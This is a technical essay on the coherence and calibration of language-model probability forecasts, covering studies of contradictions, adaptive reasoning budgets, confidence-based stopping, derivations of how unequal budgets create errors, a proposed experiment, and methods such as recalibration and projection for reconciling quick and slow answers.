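Researchers have since tested much newer models, and the simplest contradictions have become rarer. Li, He and Li (2026) cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. Their paper shares its title, *Beyond Calibration*, with the one that tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking turned off, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by an average of 12 points when the model stated them and 29 points when the researchers used token probabilities. So incoherence, like calibration, depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities.

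Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, the Gazette, is careful or careless. Separate questions ask for the chance that the plant closes, the chance that the Gazette is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The law of total probability connects the answers. With the correct values,

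0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The first product covers the case where the Gazette is careful, and the second covers the case where it is careless. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure calculated from its other answers. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did significantly worse. All seven models usually passed simpler tests, such as whether the probabilities of a set of alternatives sum to 100%.

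Within each model, the direct answer was also less accurate when it was far from the calculated answer, with an average error two to five times as large as when the two nearly matched. A user could therefore treat a contradiction between them as a warning before the outcome is known, although it wouldn't show which answer was wrong.

### Lower confidence on easier questions

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested language models' confidence in factual answers. Some of their questions have two steps, such as finding the town where a certain novelist was born and then finding its population. Someone who already knows the town has an easier question, so the researchers argue that they should be at least as confident as someone who has to find it first.

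They tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, using its stated confidence and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

| Measure | Rule | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Confidences in the different answers to a question sum to 1 | Sum off by 5.06 on average | Always satisfied |
| Conjunction consistency | Confidence in the full answer = confidence in step one × confidence in step two, given step one | Off by 0.060 | Off by 0.257 |
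| Entailment monotonicity | Confidence in the full answer is no higher than in step two, given step one | Broken on 4.9% of questions | Broken on 31.0% |

Stated confidence looks better on the last two measures only because it was close to 100% on nearly everything, and multiplying such values also gives a result close to 100%. The first measure shows that the model was almost certain of several conflicting answers to the same question. Agreement among samples always satisfies the first rule because the shares add up to 1 by definition.

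The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because with 16 samples, chance alone produces many apparent violations. If a model's true confidence were 70% on both questions, its measured confidence would be higher on the full question in about 42% of comparisons.

The rule also depends on the model getting the first step right. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that the novelist was born in Leeds and can recall the population of Leeds, but the correct town is Hull, whose population it can't recall. Being told that the town is Hull should lower its confidence in its population answer. This drop would violate monotonicity, even though the model's probabilities are coherent. Conjunction consistency has the same weakness, because it uses the model's confidence in the correct first step rather than the one it rates most likely.

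### More reasoning on each question

In Potash's results, the models that reason longest don't contradict themselves least, although they might be expected to if reasoning on each question separately improves coherence. The gaps in the table are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
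| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

These models differ in much more than how long they reason, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same questions within each model. Answers were neither more nor less coherent when the wording drew more reasoning, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13. But this test used the small differences in reasoning length that arise at a single effort setting, so it can't rule out a benefit from moving the same model from low effort to high.

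Matta and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They told Llama-3-8B to think step by step and compared the results with its ordinary answers, using agreement among samples as the measure of confidence. They say in the abstract that chain of thought improves usefulness, meaning calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, without restoring coherence, but their detailed results are more favourable. Calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, and the deviation from conjunction consistency fell from 0.244 to 0.144. Sensitivity to paraphrase hardly changed (0.498 and 0.488). Reasoning therefore improved one of their measures of coherence, although mistakes in the first step also worsen that measure, and reasoning may have corrected them.

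Separate reasoning should help most when it can produce a correct probability for every question, since correct probabilities are always coherent. This fits Potash's results. On the newspaper and fault-diagnosis problems that stated every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On problems that combined several claims and described the evidence only in words, the gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. Forecasts about a bill are more like the second kind, because the answer can't be calculated from agreed figures.

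A model can also use more computation on each question by answering it several times and averaging the results. This removes contradictions that come from random variation but not those that recur in every attempt. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gained little from five attempts because 95% of its answers were identical each time.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a larger benefit with GPT-5.1, which searched the web before forecasting. Averaging ten attempts reduced the typical error on an event and its negation from about 22 percentage points to 11. For sets of three or more alternatives whose probabilities should sum to 100%, the typical error fell only from about 47 points to 42.

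### Reasoning about the questions together

Andrews and Sarkar got a much larger effect by putting all 14 questions in one request. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about the size expected from rounding to four decimal places. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events with weaker logical links made the answers less coherent. The full list probably helps because a model can estimate the four ranges once and add them to get the other ten answers. Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on only one model, with an unusually simple set of events.

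Yuan and colleagues tried joint reasoning on varied forecasting questions, in groups of about seven. They gave GPT-5.1 a whole group with its first estimates and the logical rules, and asked it to revise all the probabilities at once, which removed every violation of the rules. When they instead asked for one answer at a time while showing it the other questions, estimates and reasoning, violations of the rules for sums fell by only 18%, and violations of the rules for ordering by 2%.

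Seeing the linked questions was therefore not enough. The two tests also differed in that only the first listed the logical rules and only the second included the earlier reasoning. But in the second, GPT-5.1 still had to answer each question without knowing how it would answer the others.

Putting questions in the same request doesn't guarantee joint reasoning either. Li, He and Li tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by an average of 6.4 points, whether Jev received ten linked questions separately or in one request. Jev may process each question independently even when they are sent together.

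The evidence therefore favours reasoning about the questions together, provided the model works out the answers jointly. None of these studies gave separate and joint reasoning the same total number of tokens, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the totals were equal.

Joint reasoning also doesn't always improve forecasts. When GPT-5.1 revised whole groups of answers at once, its Brier score worsened by 4%, from 0.152 to 0.158. When it revised one answer at a time with the earlier reasoning in view, the score improved by 6%, although most of the contradictions remained.

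The finance director could ask the model in one request for the probability of each of the four combinations of the bill passing or not and a court blocking it or not, then calculate the other probabilities from those. If the four estimates sum to 100%, her figures can't contradict each other, but she would still have to judge whether the estimates were accurate.

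## What goes wrong when linked questions get unequal budgets

Asking for all the answers in one request helps only if the model reasons enough about each one. Many systems now vary how much computation each question gets. Their designers want to save tokens without losing accuracy, and they rarely check whether the answers are still consistent with each other.

### How systems come to spend unequally

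Varying the amount of computation per input predates large language models. In 2016 Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, which let a recurrent neural network take a different number of steps on each input. The network produced a halting score after every step and moved on to the next input once the scores added up to nearly 1. Training penalized extra steps, which favored taking them only when they improved the output.

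Current systems can set the budget before, during or after a chain of thought. *CATS* (Conformalized Adaptive Test-Time Scaling) uses the effort settings that providers already offer. It estimates how likely a model is to succeed on a task at these settings, so that easy tasks get quick answers while the risk of error stays under control.

A model can also divide a budget unevenly without any such system. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam and a point value beside each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models used no tokens on 51% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro used none on 61%. The number of tokens a question received correlated at −0.48 with its position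 and at only 0.11 with its point value.

Telling the five smaller models to plan their token use lowered the untouched share from 51% to 32%, but they still gave little weight to the points. On the longest exams, all seven models scored lower, by an average of five points, than when each question was sent in a separate request with an equal share of the tokens.

These exam questions weren't linked. But if the hospital's finance director puts twenty linked questions in one request with a tight reasoning budget, she may get careful answers to the first few and guesses for the rest.

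### Splitting a question into parts

Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Plan and Budget*, divide the budget on purpose. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits a query into sub-questions and scores the difficulty of each. A formula then allocates the tokens:

tokens for part j = total budget × wⱼρⱼ ÷ Σ wₖρₖ

Here wⱼ is the part's share of the total difficulty, and ρⱼ is a weight that is usually larger for earlier parts. The main model's prompt includes a token budget for each part, and the model combines its answers at the end. In one version, ρⱼ is the square of the number of parts left, including the current one. With five equally difficult parts and 1,000 tokens, the budgets are 454, 290, 163, 72 and 18.

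The formula is a substitute for a theory in which spending b tokens on a part reduces its uncertainty to c ÷ b^β. Lin and colleagues derive the ideal budgets from this curve, but their solution is exact only when β is the same for every part. Because c and β are unknown in practice, they assume that the early parts are the most uncertain.

The table gives results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TravelPlanner, a test in which a model must plan a trip that satisfies a list of constraints.

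| Method | Plans that meet the constraints | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No sub-questions | 14.3% | 1,430 |
| Sub-questions, no limit | 20.2% | 1,344 |
| Sub-questions, one overall limit | 22.6% | 1,241 |
| Sub-questions, equal budgets | 20.7% | 1,228 |
| Sub-questions, squared weights | 23.1% | 1,149 |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the task. Unequal budgets beat equal ones by 2.4 points, not much more than the spread between runs. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the best version for R1-Distill-Llama-70B raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.0% with 36% fewer tokens, while o4-mini lost about two points.

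Lin and colleagues call a poor match between effort and difficulty "reasoning miscalibration", but they measure accuracy and token use, not confidence. The final answer depends on both an answer that got 18 tokens and one that got 454, and their results don't show whether the first deserves as much trust as the second.

### Stopping when the reasoning levels off

Other methods monitor the chain of thought and end it early. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a probe that uses a model's activations after each step to estimate the chance that stopping there would give the same answer as the full chain. Reasoning stops once the average of the last ten estimates passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using 450 separate questions, to keep errors below a chosen rate.

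On one problem, the probe's estimate was 0.72 when the model first reached the right answer. It fell to 0.48 while the model checked its work, then rose to 0.99 when the model reached the same answer again.

The method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy on 50 held-out questions from the same collection as its training data. On three other benchmarks, it cut them by at most 20%. In a second version, the probe estimated whether the answer was right instead of whether it would stay the same. This version was overconfident, even though its training data included the correct answers.

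An answer can stop changing because the model has solved the problem or because it is stuck. Wu and colleagues found that their method tended to cut the most reasoning from problems the model couldn't solve even with its full budget. A short chain of thought may therefore mean that a question was easy or too hard for the model, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell which.

### Stopping when confidence is high

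If a system draws several answers to each question, it can save tokens by stopping as soon as one looks good enough. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, first train the model to give better confidence. The model answers each training question many times and rates every response. The target confidence for an answer is its share of the total:

target = sum of confidences in matching responses ÷ sum of all confidences

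Suppose three responses give the answer 12, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth gives 15, with a confidence of 0.6. The target for 12 is 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.8. The model learns to give that figure after a single response, without drawing the others. Training doesn't require correct answers, so a mistake the model makes consistently also gets a high target.

After training, the model generates responses one at a time and stops at the first whose confidence reaches a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on school mathematics from 13.7% to 3.8%. On the MathQA benchmark, choosing the most confident of 16 responses gave 81.0% accuracy, while the stopping rule gave 83.6% with an average of 16 responses. *CaTS*, the version of this work at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports the same 83.6% but a lower baseline of 73.7%.

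Better calibration explains little of that gain. When Huang and colleagues applied the stopping rule with confidence from the original, untrained model, accuracy was already 83.4%. Training mattered more for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an object-counting test, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 70.8%.

In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward a model for right answers and appropriate confidence. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average expected calibration error (ECE) on three text benchmarks from 33.7% to 10.7%. They then sample answers to a question, add up the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and stop sampling when the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. This stopping rule outperformed majority voting while cutting the sampling budget by a factor of up to 12.

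### Where confidence is reliable enough to use

A system can use confidence to route a question before reasoning, to stop reasoning partway through, or to weight finished answers in a vote. Li, Du and colleagues tested all three uses in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026). They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, each with a different method. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model guides it token by token.

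The study's confidence score measures how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens. Because the score isn't a probability, the study shows how well confidence ranks questions and answers, but not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which problems the model will solve, and accuracy on AIME 2024 before and after stopping low-confidence chains. It also gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with an ordinary vote and with a vote among the most confident 10% of answers.

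| Training | Before reasoning: AUROC | During: all tokens; 30% of tokens | After: ordinary vote; confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.526 | 18.8%; 26.9% | 59.8%; 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6%; 22.9% | 57.4%; 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%; 26.5% | 58.5%; 53.5% |

No version of the model was best at everything. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than chance at identifying the problems it would solve, but its confidence in finished answers improved the vote by more than five points. Distillation had nearly the opposite effect. Late in its reasoning chains, the distilled model was more confident on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

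Li and colleagues therefore propose using confidence only from the part of the chain where it is informative. This raised the reinforcement-learning model's voting accuracy to 63.5% and improved early stopping in the distilled model by up to 4.3 points. The rule depends on how far through the chain a token is, which a live system would have to estimate while the chain is still being generated. The study also covers only mathematics and models built on one 7-billion-parameter base.

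For linked questions, the result means that two confidence scores from the same model may not be comparable. If the model answers one question immediately and reasons for 5,000 tokens about another, one score may be a much better guide than the other to whether its answer is correct.

Unequal budgets can cause at least four further problems. Each follows from arithmetic and the assumptions given with it, but none of these studies measured them on linked questions.

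### Derivation 1: useful reasoning creates contradictions

Quick and slow answers can both be calibrated and still contradict each other, as the earlier example of 100 bills showed. Suppose a model answering quickly gives every bill a 60% chance of passing, but after thinking longer gives half of the bills a 10% chance of failing and the rest a 70% chance. The two answers for any one bill then add up to 70% or 130% instead of 100%.

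Either way, a bettor can gain 30 cents on total stakes of $2, so the arbitrage profit is 0.15.

The size of the contradiction depends on how much the extra reasoning changed the estimate. Let q be the quick chance of passing, and let s be the slow one, which is 1 minus the slow chance of failing. Then

arbitrage profit = |q − s| ÷ 2

If the slow estimate is calibrated and takes account of everything behind the quick one, the mean squared difference between q and s equals the improvement in the Brier score. It follows that

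mean squared arbitrage profit = (quick Brier score − slow Brier score) ÷ 4

In the example, the improvement is 0.09, and 0.09 ÷ 4 = 0.15². So the more the extra reasoning improves a forecast, the more that forecast will contradict quick answers to linked questions. Under these assumptions, unequal budgets lead to contradictions even when the model reasons well at both budgets, unless the extra reasoning never changes an estimate.

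### Derivation 2: opposite errors cancel in the average

Suppose that when a system states 80% confidence, its quick answers are right 70% of the time and its slow answers 90% of the time. If half of the answers are quick, 80% of all the answers are right, and a calibration test that ignores the budget shows no error. If the provider then lowers the default effort so that 80% of the answers are quick, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%. The stated 80% is now six points too high, even though the model and the questions are the same.

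Someone who combines answers has this problem even when the overall mix stays the same. For example, two answers might each have a stated confidence of 80% and be independently right or wrong.

| Budgets | Stated chance that both are right | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both quick | 64% | 49% |
| One quick, one slow | 64% | 63% |
| Both slow | 64% | 81% |

On trivia, the smaller model in *CALIBER* was four points underconfident before reasoning and eight points overconfident afterwards. If a pool held two estimates made before reasoning for every one made afterwards, these errors would cancel and the pool's overconfidence gap would be zero.

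With adaptive methods, the mix of budgets changes whenever someone adjusts a threshold or users start asking harder questions. A calibration test should therefore report results separately for each budget, and ideally also for each reason the model stopped thinking.

### Derivation 3: stopping on high confidence selects lucky errors

Suppose that 60 of 100 bills will pass. On each attempt, the system gives half the bills a 90% chance of passing and the other half a 30% chance. Every attempt is calibrated, so of the 50 bills given 90%, 45 will pass and 5 won't. A bill that will pass therefore has a 75% chance of getting a 90% forecast (45 out of 60), and a bill that will fail has a 12.5% chance (5 out of 40).

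Now suppose the system tries again whenever it gets 30% and stops as soon as it gets 90%. Assume it starts afresh each time, so the attempts are independent for any given bill.

| Attempts allowed | Passing bills that reach 90% | Failing bills that reach 90% | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 3 | 59 | 13 | 82% |
| 10 | 60 | 29 | 67% |

Each new attempt is another chance for the model to give a high probability, by luck, to a bill that will fail. After ten attempts, a stated 90% is right only two-thirds of the time, even though each attempt was calibrated on its own.

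The error arises because the system discards the earlier low figures. A bill that gets 30% and then 90% should end up at 72%, because about 11 passing bills and 4 failing ones produce that sequence. If confidence takes account of everything so far and is a true martingale, the optional stopping theorem implies that stopping does no harm.

The earlier example of a formula with four cases shows why. The reasoner starts out 60% confident that the formula is always true and reaches 86% after three successful checks. Of 100 such formulas, 70 pass those three checks and 60 of those are always true, so a reasoner who stops there is right 86% of the time.

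Several experiments suggest that real stopping rules are vulnerable to this problem. Wu and colleagues attribute their correctness probe's overconfidence to problems in the test set that the model can't solve. On these problems, every stop is an error, and each further step is another chance to stop.

Stopping very early is also risky. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of right and wrong chains from two models. The wrong chains had slightly higher average token confidence during the first 30% of the chain, and the right ones had higher confidence only later. The paper's method waits for a complete chain before it decides whether to accept the answer, check it or try another approach. When most of its decisions on a problem were to accept, the answer was right 92.6% of the time.

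If a rule stops the model's reasoning once an answer looks certain, the budget each linked question gets is related to the model's errors, because the quick answers include wrong ones that happened to look certain early. An answer that took longer may be more reliable than a quick one even if its stated confidence is lower.

### Derivation 4: small errors multiply

The finance director may need a whole chain of events. The bill has to leave committee, pass the House, pass the Senate, get the president's signature and survive in court. Suppose the system gives each step a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier steps succeed, but steps like these succeed only 80% of the time. Then

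stated chance = 0.9⁵ = 0.59

actual chance = 0.8⁵ = 0.33

Over five steps, a 10-point error at each step becomes a 26-point error in the whole plan, and a plan that looked more likely than not to succeed will probably fail. Over n steps, the stated chance of success is too high by a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.8)ⁿ, which is 1.8 for five steps and 3.2 for ten.

If the system spends most of its budget on the early steps, its errors may be concentrated in the later ones. Suppose it gives each step a 90% chance, which is accurate for the first two steps, but the true chance for each of the last three is 80%. The actual chance of all five happening is 0.9² × 0.8³, or about 41%, still 18 points below the stated 59%. More reasoning about the committee vote can't fix that, because that estimate was already accurate.

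The calculation assumes that the system's errors at different steps are independent. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all five succeed could be as high as 80%. Answers in a linked set often share assumptions, so the true figure may be far from 33%. Multiplying the stated numbers gives 59% whether or not the errors are independent.

### An experiment with mixed budgets

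A brief search found no experiment that deliberately mixes budgets within sets of linked questions, though one may exist. Potash's test of the law of total probability comes closest, but it kept each model at a single effort setting throughout.

The 3,198 items he has released would suit the missing experiment because they come with exact probabilities, which would let researchers measure errors without waiting for events. For the item about the Gazette and the textile factory, researchers could ask for six probabilities: that the factory closes, that it doesn't, that the Gazette is careful, that it is careless, that the factory closes if the Gazette is careful, and that it closes if the Gazette is careless.

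The experiment could run as follows.

1. Choose 500 items that describe the evidence in words. When an item states every number, current models calculate the answer almost exactly, which leaves little for extra effort to change.
2. Ask each question in a separate conversation at low and at high effort, with three wordings each time. That makes 36 answers per item and 18,000 in total.
3. Combine the answers afterwards. Since no answer depends on another, the same data supply all 64 ways of assigning low or high effort to the six questions.

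The three wordings help show which contradictions are only noise. In Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted themselves by the same amount on average, but GLM's contradictions mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's persisted. Negative questions also need careful wording. *Beyond Calibration*, by Li, He and Li, uses "Is it true that the label is not..." because people can read "Is the label not...?" as a hint at the answer.

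Researchers would also have to check that the effort setting changed the amount of reasoning. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used similar numbers of tokens at low, medium and high effort. Mixed budgets could appear to have no effect on such a model because it reasoned about the same amount at each setting.

For the chances that the factory closes and that it doesn't, let the squared gap be the square of the amount by which the two answers miss a total of 1. The effect of mixing budgets is then

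average squared gap with mixed budgets − ½ × (average with both low + average with both high)

Models contradict themselves even at equal budgets. This subtraction removes the part that comes from independent random error, leaving the mean squared difference between the model's quick and slow beliefs. According to the first derivation, that difference should roughly match the improvement in the Brier score from the extra reasoning. If it is much larger, the extra reasoning moves estimates more than it improves them.

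The other derivations need different comparisons.

| Possible problem | Comparison | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors cancel | Calibration at each effort level and for all answers together | Errors in opposite directions at the two levels and a smaller error overall |
| Stopping selects lucky errors | Repeated attempts that stop at 90%, against a single attempt at each question | Answers that stop at 90% are right less often than single answers at 90% |
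| Small errors multiply | Chains of two to ten linked steps | The ratio of stated to actual probability grows with the number of steps |

At medium effort, 18,000 answers would cost about $45 from GPT-6.1 Sol and $200 from Claude Opus 5.5, based on the roughly $4 and $18 Potash paid for 1,590 answers from each. High effort would cost more.

These items give the model all the evidence, so the researchers should add a set of real forecasts, such as whether a bill will pass, whether it will fail, and whether a court will block it. With more time on these questions, a model might find a reason it missed in its quick answer, and the two answers could differ by much more. The forecasts should also include a condition in which every question gets medium effort and the total number of tokens matches the mixed sets. This would test whether a fixed budget helps more when it is concentrated on the hardest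 question or spread evenly across the set.

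## Ways to combine quick and slow answers

Until someone runs that experiment, a system that has already given linked questions unequal budgets has to work with the answers it has. Suppose the hospital's finance director gets a quick answer that the bill has a 60% chance of passing and a slow answer that it has a 70% chance of failing. These add up to 130% instead of 100%. A builder would probably start with the repairs that need the least computation, which correct each answer using past results and then adjust the pair to total 100%. Querying the model again uses more tokens, and retraining it takes far more computation.

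### Correcting each budget separately

Recalibration uses past answers to learn how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Platt scaling, a common method, does this with two numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The builder chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. A value of a below 1 pulls every answer towards 50%. With a = 0.6 and b = 0, for example, 90% becomes 79% and 60% becomes 56%. Changing b moves all the answers up or down.

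Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, used this method in a forecasting system called BLF. The system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which searches for evidence step by step and rewrites a short summary of its beliefs after each search. Murphy tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data such as stock prices and temperatures. BLF's errors differed between these sources, so he also tried a hierarchical version of Platt scaling:

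corrected probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b + δₛ)

Each source s has its own offset δₛ. A penalty on large offsets keeps the correction for a source with few past answers close to the shared correction.

The table gives the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The single-step version of Gemini answers without searching. "Hints" are market prices and the historical frequency of similar events.

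| System | No correction | Shared correction | Offset for each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| BLF with hints | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Single-step Gemini | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| Single-step Gemini with hints | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

Neither correction made a significant overall difference to BLF, although Murphy says in the abstract that hierarchical calibration gave a significant gain. The offsets did help single-step Gemini, especially with hints. For some sources, the hints were already accurate and close to 0% or 100%, and a shared correction pulled them towards the middle.

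A builder could replace the sources with budgets and fit one offset for quick answers and another for slow ones. This would correct a budget whose probabilities are all too high or all too low, but not one that is overconfident in both directions. Suppose events that slow answers put at 90% happen 80% of the time, and events they put at 10% happen 20% of the time. An offset that lowers 90% to 80% also lowers 10% to 5%, when it should rise to 20%. Each budget therefore needs its own a and b, particularly if longer reasoning inflates confidence.

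Fitting these numbers requires resolved questions at every budget, as the conformal correction by Hobor and colleagues did. It also assumes that each budget will keep getting the same kinds of questions. If a router sends easy questions to the low budget, the correction for that budget partly reflects how easy they are, and it becomes outdated when the routing threshold changes.

Recalibration doesn't make linked answers coherent, and it can break coherence they already have. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, a 60% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing become 65% and 45%. Setting b to zero prevents this for an event and its opposite, but not for larger sets. When a is 0.6, three alternatives at 33.3% each become 39.7% each, for a total of 119%. Matta and colleagues report more generally that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of coherence unchanged. Builders should therefore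 recalibrate first and make the answers coherent afterwards.

### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the random error before the builder compares budgets. BLF runs five independent trials and averages their log-odds, which keeps the result slightly further from 50% than an ordinary average would. For example, the ordinary average of 90% and 60% is 75%, while averaging their log-odds gives 79%.

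Running five trials instead of one raised BLF's Brier Index by 1.2 points, equivalent to a fall of about 0.007 in the Brier score. No correction improved the full system as clearly. Averaging the trials in log-odds beat the ordinary average by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Changing Gemini's thinking level from high to medium made no significant difference either.

Averaging gives every trial the same weight, even when the system finds something in one trial that it misses in the others. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" on its maps before July 2025, which it did not. In one trial, the system discovered that the site uses fixed images, which take a long time to update, and lowered its forecast from 65% to 28%. It missed this in the other four trials, and the average of the five forecasts was 57%.

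Averaging a quick and a slow answer has the same weakness. If the slow answer uses a precedent found only after ten minutes of reasoning, averaging it with the quick answer discards part of the information from that precedent.

### How much weight the quick answer deserves

The director's slow 70% chance of failing implies a 30% chance of passing, half the quick estimate. If r is the final chance of passing, the simplest repair picks the r that changes the two answers least:

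(r − 0.6)² + ((1 − r) − 0.7)²

This is smallest at r = 0.45, halfway between 60% and 30%. Statisticians call this step a projection because it moves the answers to the nearest coherent set.

Equal weights make sense if the two answers are equally reliable. Suppose instead that each answer equals an ideal forecast plus an error, with an error variance of 0.04 for quick answers and 0.01 for slow ones. These variances correspond to typical errors of 20 and 10 points. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best weights are proportional to 1 ÷ variance, which is 25 for the quick answer and 100 for the slow one:

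r = (25 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3) ÷ 125 = 0.36

Errors from the same model are unlikely to be independent, because both answers rely on the same training and may share the same mistakes. If c is the covariance of the errors, the share of the weight that goes to the quick answer is

w = (slow variance − c) ÷ (quick variance + slow variance − 2c)

With a covariance of 0.005, w falls from 1/5 to 1/8 and the combined chance of passing falls to 34%. If the quick answer is the slow answer with more noise added, it contains all of the slow answer's error. The covariance is then 0.01, w is zero, and the director should ignore the quick answer.

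| Assumption | Weight on the quick answer | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable | 1/2 | 45% | 55% |
| Independent errors, variances 0.04 and 0.01 | 1/5 | 36% | 64% |
| Quick answer is a noisier version of the slow one | 0 | 30% | 70% |

Nobody can observe an ideal forecast, but a builder can work out the weight from past questions that the system answered at both budgets. Let B_q and B_s be the Brier scores of the quick and slow answers, and let D be the mean squared difference between the two, with both expressed as the chance of the same event. A mixture with weight w on the quick answer has the Brier score

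w × B_q + (1 − w) × B_s − w(1 − w) × D

This is lowest when

w = ½ − (B_q − B_s) ÷ 2D

If both budgets score equally well, the quick answer gets half the weight. If the slow answer is calibrated and takes account of everything behind the quick one, B_q − B_s equals D, as derived earlier, and the quick answer's weight is zero. A negative weight means the slow answers didn't move far enough from the quick ones. With a small sample it may be noise, so a cautious builder would use zero.

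Suppose the quick answers scored 0.22, the slow ones scored 0.19, and D was 0.05. The best weight for the quick answer is then 0.5 − 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2, which gives a Brier score of 0.188. This is only 0.002 better than using the slow answer alone. Equal weights give 0.1925, which is worse than the slow answer alone.

The weight is an average over past questions, so it may be wrong for a particular one. For instance, a quick answer can be better than its record suggests when the slow reasoning contains a mistake.

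In larger sets of related questions, the slow answer may only set a limit on the quick one. In the director's other pair, the quick answer is a 10% chance that the bill passes, and the slow answer is an 18% chance that it passes and a court then blocks it. Equal weights move both to 14%, and weights of 25 for the quick answer and 100 for the slow one move both to 16.4%. If she ignores the quick answer, she knows only that the chance of passing is at least 18%. She then needs a new estimate, which she can't get by weighting these two numbers.

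### What projection guarantees

The equal-weight projection needs no past results, and it lowers the total Brier penalty of any incoherent set of forecasts, whatever the outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved more generally that for every continuous proper scoring rule, any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no coherent set can be improved on in this way.

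The proof for the Brier score is geometric. It represents the forecasts as a point f and each possible outcome as a point v, whose coordinates are 1 for events that happen and 0 for those that don't.

1. The coherent forecasts are the averages of the outcome points, so they form a solid shape with no dents, and the straight line between any two coherent points stays inside it.
2. Let g be the coherent point nearest to f. The angle at g between the directions to f and to any outcome v is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving slightly from g towards v would lead to a coherent point closer to f.
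3. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from f to v is then at least the squared distance from f to g plus the squared distance from g to v.
4. The squared distance from a forecast to the outcome is its total Brier penalty, so the projection lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance from f to g, whatever happens.

The table shows the total squared error of the director's two answers under each repair. The last column gives the expected total if the slow answer is right and the bill has a 30% chance of passing.

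| Passes; fails | Total if the bill passes | Total if it fails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%; 70% (original) | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.510 |
| 45%; 55% | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0.465 |
| 36%; 64% | 0.819 | 0.259 | 0.427 |
| 30%; 70% | 0.980 | 0.180 | 0.420 |

Only the equal-weight repair beats the original answers whether or not the bill passes. The other two do better on average if the slow answer deserves more trust, but much worse if the bill passes. Whether they are safe to use depends on the director's judgment about the two budgets.

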